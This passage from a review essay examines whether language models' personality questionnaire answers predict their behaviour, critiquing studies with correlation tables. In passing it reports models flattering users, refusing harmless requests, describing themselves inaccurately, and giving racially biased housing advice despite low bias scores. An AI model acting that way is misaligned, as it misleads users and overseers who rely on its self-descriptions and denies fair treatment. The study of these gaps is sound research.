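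Lin's proposal of "computational analogs" allows for such a trait. An analog keeps a concept's role in psychological theory without assuming that a model works like a human mind. For conscientiousness, it might be a lasting tendency to check work and finish tasks, whether or not the model feels a sense of duty. An analog of anxiety is harder to define, so the trait interpretation may be reasonable for only some of the Big Five.

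## Testing whether a stable disposition lies behind the answers

A stable disposition should also affect how a model behaves outside the questionnaire. If its answers describe it as cautious, it should act more cautiously than other models when people use it. Its scores should stay about the same in a new conversation, late in a long one, and when the tester replaces the rating scale with another format. If further training makes the model more cautious, its answers should change along with its behaviour.

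A model told to play a described person can also do some of this, as long as the description stays in the prompt. Tests of models in their default state, with no assigned persona, are therefore the most informative, but the best-known evidence comes from tests of models given personas.

### Agreement with other questionnaires

Psychologists have linked each Big Five trait to other characteristics, such as mood and aggression. Serapio-García and colleagues used 11 scales from other questionnaires to check whether models' IPIP-NEO scores showed the same links.

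| Trait | Related scales | Relation in people | Result in tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Positive and negative mood | Strongly positive, moderately negative | Mostly excellent, but weak in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct |
| Agreeableness | Physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger, hostility | Strongly negative | Moderate to excellent in Llama 2-Chat, poor in Mistral 7B Instruct |
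| Conscientiousness | Valuing achievement, conformity and security | Positive | 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59 in Flan-PaLM 540B |
| Neuroticism | Negative and positive mood | Strongly positive, moderately negative | Excellent |
| Openness | Confidence in one's creativity, seeing oneself as creative | Positive | 0.59 to 0.84 in the larger PaLM and Llama 2 models |

Base models mostly failed these checks, and the researchers suggest that criterion validity may emerge only through instruction tuning. They make an exception for agreeableness in the PaLM family. Base PaLM 62B also passed on that trait, so they concluded that size mattered more than tuning there. As noted earlier, it probably passed because its ratings moved together regardless of the items' content, so this result is poor evidence that size can replace tuning.

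The tuned models' results have a different weakness, because each model completed all 11 scales under the same personas. If a model tended to describe some personas more favourably than others, nearly every correlation in the table would have the expected sign.

The pairs of traits and scales that theory does not link are more informative. Five traits and 11 scales give 55 correlations, all of which a tester can calculate from the published responses. If agreeableness predicted creativity about as well as openness did, favourability would be a better explanation than a stable disposition.

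### Social media posts written under trait prompts

Serapio-García and colleagues recognized this weakness and added a test that didn't rely on a second questionnaire. They had Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o write social media status updates. Each of the 2,250 prompts combined one of 50 biographical descriptions with adjectives that set one Big Five trait to one of nine levels. The models had already answered the IPIP-NEO under the same prompts. A separate program, Apply Magic Sauce, then estimated personality from the updates.

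The average correlation between questionnaire scores and the estimates from the posts was 0.67. The researchers compare this with an average of 0.38 between people's questionnaire scores and their own social media language. They conclude that the questionnaire accurately captures latent personality levels that appear in the models' later behaviour.

The result does show that the models' role-play carries over from rating items to writing. But the prompt influenced both the answers and the posts, so they could agree without any disposition in the model. If nothing else links two measures, their correlation is roughly the product of their correlations with the common cause. The prompted trait level correlated with the text-based estimates at about 0.77 on average. If it correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.87, the expected correlation between questionnaire and text would be

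0.87 × 0.77 = 0.67

The 0.87 is an assumption, though the published averages were at least 0.80 for 11 of the 12 models in the experiment that set one trait at a time. The calculation is also rough because the 0.77 comes from the 450 prompts that targeted each trait, while the observed 0.67 covers all 2,250 prompts. Still, the prompt could plausibly explain the whole result.

The comparison with people is also too favourable to the models. The models were prompted to show extreme levels of traits such as extraversion before they wrote posts, while the people were not, and a wider range of trait levels produces higher correlations. The models may also have repeated the prompts' vocabulary in their posts. Flan-PaLM's most frequent words under prompts for extremely high neuroticism included "depressed", "nervous" and "stressed".

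A better analysis would compare only the 50 profiles prompted with the same trait and level, and check whether those with higher questionnaire scores also produced posts with higher estimates of that trait. A positive correlation would show that the scores contain information beyond the requested level, although that information could still come from the biographies. The experiment can't show whether a model's default answers predict its default behaviour, because every prompt requested a trait.

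### Contreras's test of 25 models without personas

To capture differences between chatbots that questionnaires designed for humans might miss, Contreras wrote 300 items about assistant behaviour, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. In 240 of them, the model rated a statement such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse" from 1 to 5. The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses.

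He gave the items to 25 tuned models from 17 developers, without personas. Factor analysis of the 240 rated items produced five factors based on 100 of them. The factors were nearly the same when he analysed separate halves of the repeated runs. None of the factors' correlations with Big Five scores remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user messages. One user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and another wants to know the difference between a crocodile and an alligator. Each model replied to every message five times, giving 2,500 responses. He recruited 151 people to rate 300 of these responses on the same five factors, and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate all 2,500, except that no model rated responses from its own developer's models.

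The table shows correlations across the 25 models, with 95% confidence intervals for the comparison between questionnaire scores and human ratings.

| Factor | Meaning of a high score | Alpha | Questionnaire and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.97 | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | 0.97 | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 |
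| Guardedness | Refuses or hesitates over ambiguous requests | 0.94 | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | 0.94 | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 |
| Mean | | | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.51 |

The questionnaire met every usual standard of reliability, but its scores barely predicted how people rated the models' behaviour. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average in guardedness, while the human raters scored it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it far below average, but the raters scored it slightly above average.

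Unreliable human ratings could explain low correlations, so Contreras estimated their reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings in half. Reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the factor. By the formula given earlier for the effect of unreliability on correlations, even a perfect link would appear as a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78. When Contreras divided each observed correlation by the maximum for that factor, four factors remained between −0.18 and 0.26. Only Verbosity, which rose to 0.71, had a sizeable link to behaviour. However, models that described themselves as wordy did not clearly write more words (the correlation was 0.12). Verbosity scores seem to relate more to unrequested additions than to length.

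With only 25 models, the evidence against a correlation is weaker for individual factors than for the average. The interval for the average excludes a moderate correlation, but those for responsiveness and boldness extend to almost 0.5. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The models also aren't independent, because several share a developer.

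The results also depend on the choice of user messages. A question about alligators, for instance, gives a model little opportunity to be cautious. When Contreras used only the four messages designed to bring out guardedness, the correlation between guardedness scores and the human ratings rose from −0.14 to 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. The correlation for responsiveness fell from 0.18 to −0.42 when he used only the four messages designed for it. He treats these results as leads for further research because each rests on very few ratings. They still make the guardedness result less conclusive than he suggests, and a repeat of the study should use many more messages for each factor.

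In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras did not reverse-score the items that ran opposite to their factor. For guardedness, the faulty score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one. Fixing the mistake removed a positive correlation he had reported with behaviour, but did not change the overall conclusion.

The study also shows a risk in using language models as judges. Responsiveness scores correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A tester who used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked fairly well on this factor. Response length and formatting did not explain the difference. Contreras suggests that the judges' ratings and the questionnaire answers may both reflect a learned idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. However, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) and wouldn't survive correction for testing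 five factors.

### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behaviour that matters more to users. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then set each model a related task.

To test for sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates and counted the gender-stereotyped words. To test for racism, they had users who differed only in their stated race ask where to live in large US cities, and checked whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. To test morality, they had the models advise people facing dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague, and used GPT-4o to judge which moral values the advice supported.

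Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another much as theory predicts. Sexism scores correlated with racism scores at 0.47, for example, and support for authority correlated at 0.43 with "benevolent" sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. But none of the scores predicted behaviour well. Their correlations with behaviour were at best weakly positive, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women that emphasized their warmth and generosity.

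Questionnaires can therefore correlate as expected even when the answers are not linked to behaviour, so the criterion results of Serapio-García and colleagues need support from other kinds of evidence.

Jung and colleagues suggest that openly offensive items trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. A model might reject "Women are too easily offended" because its developer trained it to reject such statements, and still reproduce stereotypes it learned from ordinary text. This would explain why the scores were misleading. However, the study used only one behavioural task for each construct, and stereotyped wording in a letter is not the same as hostility to women. Another task might have matched the scores more closely.

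Han and colleagues also found that persona prompts moved questionnaire scores in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on behavioural tasks. Role-play evidently carries over less well to some tasks than it did to social media posts. Writing a post gives a model a more obvious opportunity to express a character than many other tasks do.

### Persistence across formats and long conversations

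In Contreras's study, the models' scores were very stable when he repeated the same items in new conversations, with correlations of at least 0.965 between the two halves of the runs. The scores were not stable when the format changed. For each of the 12 kinds of behaviour that the items covered, he compared scores from the rated statements with scores from the situations with four possible responses, and the average correlation was −0.07. For example, a model could rate itself as unlikely to give unrequested detail and then choose the most detailed response to an imagined user.

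Contreras also cites a case from Li and colleagues (2024) in which Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the BFI but 5 out of 5 when it responded to a described situation. People's answers vary with format too, but a stable disposition should produce at least some agreement between the two scores.

Persistence within a conversation is a separate problem. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) studied it in seven models, including GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The models played people with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or answered without a persona. The researchers used a 12-item clinical scale, scored from 0 to 36, with separate forms for self-report and observers.

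In the first experiment, each model described a working day and completed the self-report form. Three language models then rated the description without seeing the persona prompt.

| Condition | Mean self-report | Mean observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| No persona | 14.7 | 2.2 |

The three persona conditions ranked in the expected order on both measures. Without a persona, the models reported moderate symptoms but showed almost none in their descriptions. The default self-report was more than six times the observer rating, though some gap is understandable because observers can only rate symptoms that appear in the text. The average answer in this condition was about 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the models may have chosen middling answers to items that don't apply to them.

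The second experiment used conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner. The researchers measured self-reports and observer ratings after turns 6, 12 and 18. From turn 6 to turn 18, self-reports in the persona conditions changed by no more than 0.2 points on average, while observer ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. The decline for the high persona was largest in GPT 5.1, at 5.5 points, and smallest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.6.

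A tester who relied on the questionnaire would have missed this change. The persona prompt listed the kinds of symptoms that the self-report form covers, so a model could keep giving the same answers even as its conversation became more ordinary. Because the raters read all the turns so far, the decline in the later turns alone may be larger than the decline in the ratings.

The raters were language models, which Contreras's results give reason to distrust. To check their ratings, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five psychologists rate 20 of the descriptions from the first experiment, and the two sets of ratings agreed very closely (0.95). The psychologists did not rate the long conversations, where agreement among the model raters fell from 0.83 after turn 6 to 0.69 after turn 18.

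In the earlier *Stick to Your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models a values questionnaire after simulated conversations on different topics. When the models played personas, the personas' questionnaire rankings on each value changed considerably between conversations, and changed more when the conversations were longer. It may have been easier for models to answer consistently as the ADHD personas because those personas' prompts described the measured symptoms so directly.

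### Training that changes answers and behaviour together

The best evidence for trait formation comes from experiments that change a model by training. If a tester only compares existing models, a weak correlation between answers and behaviour might mean that questionnaires can't measure models' dispositions, that the models differ too little, or that the behavioural task was a poor choice. Training lets the tester create a large difference and check whether the model's answers change with it.

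In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained some models on examples in which the respondent always chose the riskier of several economic options, and others on examples with the safer choice. The examples did not describe the choices as risky or cautious. When later asked about themselves, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as more willing to take risks. Models trained to write insecure code could likewise report that their code was insecure.

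The prompt contained no persona description, and the training examples contained no self-descriptions to copy. Changing the models' behaviour had changed their self-reports to match, as the trait interpretation predicts. Imitation could also explain this result if the models had learned to play a reckless character, but a character that persists without a prompt is close to the kind of acquired trait described earlier.

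In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for a stable disposition in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They compared the activations when the model was told to show a trait, such as flattering the user, with those when it was told to avoid the trait. The average difference gives a direction in the space of activations. Moving the activations along this direction made the model's responses more flattering. When further training shifted the activations along the same direction, the size of the shift correlated strongly with the change in the model's behaviour.

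This study comes closer than any questionnaire result to meeting the causal criterion from Borsboom and colleagues, because shifting the model's activations along a particular direction changed its behaviour predictably. However, the researchers mainly measured open-ended responses, so the study doesn't show that the same direction drives answers to a personality questionnaire. A tester could check this by shifting the activations along that direction and then giving the model the IPIP-NEO.

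These experiments show that self-report can follow behaviour, and Contreras's results suggest that it usually doesn't in existing chatbots. The two findings are compatible. Betley and colleagues trained models for one narrow, extreme behaviour and then asked them about it. Commercial developers train for many things at once, and their examples may include statements about what kind of assistant the model is. A model could learn to call itself careful from some examples and learn how to handle risky requests from others. Contreras proposes a similar explanation, that training shapes a coherent self-presentation without making behaviour match it.

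To test for a stable disposition, a tester could train four versions of one open base model: one on examples of cautious behaviour, one on cautious self-descriptions, one on both, and one on neither. If a single disposition drives answers and behaviour, either kind of training should change both. If training on self-descriptions changes only the questionnaire scores, those scores are a poor guide to what the model does. The test should include behaviour and item formats that did not appear in training, because otherwise a model could pass by repeating what it had practised.

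### Whether the link with behaviour grows with size or tuning

Larger and instruction-tuned models give more consistent answers, but most of the research doesn't test whether their answers predict behaviour better. Serapio-García and colleagues ran their social media test only on the largest model in each family. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did not analyse the effect of model size and included no base models.

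Han and colleagues found that tuned models gave steadier scores than their base versions, but that self-reports still did not reliably predict behaviour. More consistent answers from tuned models are therefore not enough to show that self-reports and behaviour are linked.

Jung and colleagues found that, within a model family, larger models tended to score as less racist on the questionnaire but to show more bias in housing recommendations. This trend is only descriptive, but larger models could plausibly be better at recognizing what the questionnaire measures and also know more about which neighbourhoods are wealthy. Size would then lower the score and increase the biased behaviour, producing a negative correlation across models rather than the positive one expected if the questionnaire predicted behaviour.

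Contreras's panel includes models of different sizes from the same developers. He found no effect of size on questionnaire scores that survived correction for multiple tests. He did not test whether size affected the link between scores and behaviour, but his published results allow a rough check because they list each model's questionnaire scores and human ratings in standard deviations from the panel's average. The table gives the mean absolute difference between each model's scores and ratings across the five factors. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average.

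| Developer | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5) | 1.29 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4, Mini, Nano) | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash) | 1.29 | – | 1.69 |

In each of the three families, the largest model has the smallest difference, as we would expect if the link grew with size. But the middle models do worse than the smallest ones, and only GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano do better than unrelated scores would. The human ratings behind these figures mostly have standard errors of 0.5 to 1.1, so the pattern could easily be chance. The order of size again comes from the product names.

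A convincing comparison across existing models would need a very large sample. If the correlation between scores and behaviour were 0.10 in small models and 0.50 in large ones, detecting that difference with the usual 80% power would take about 80 reasonably independent models of each size.

Training many versions of a few open models is more realistic. A tester could take a small and a large model from one family, train 80 versions of each towards different levels of caution, and correlate questionnaire scores with rated behaviour across the versions. Both models should receive the same training examples, and the tester should report how much behaviour varied at each size. If the large model changed more with training, its correlation would be higher because its versions differed more, which is also why vivid personas raise alpha. Running the experiment on base and instruction-tuned versions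 of each model would also show whether instruction tuning strengthens the relationship between scores and behaviour.
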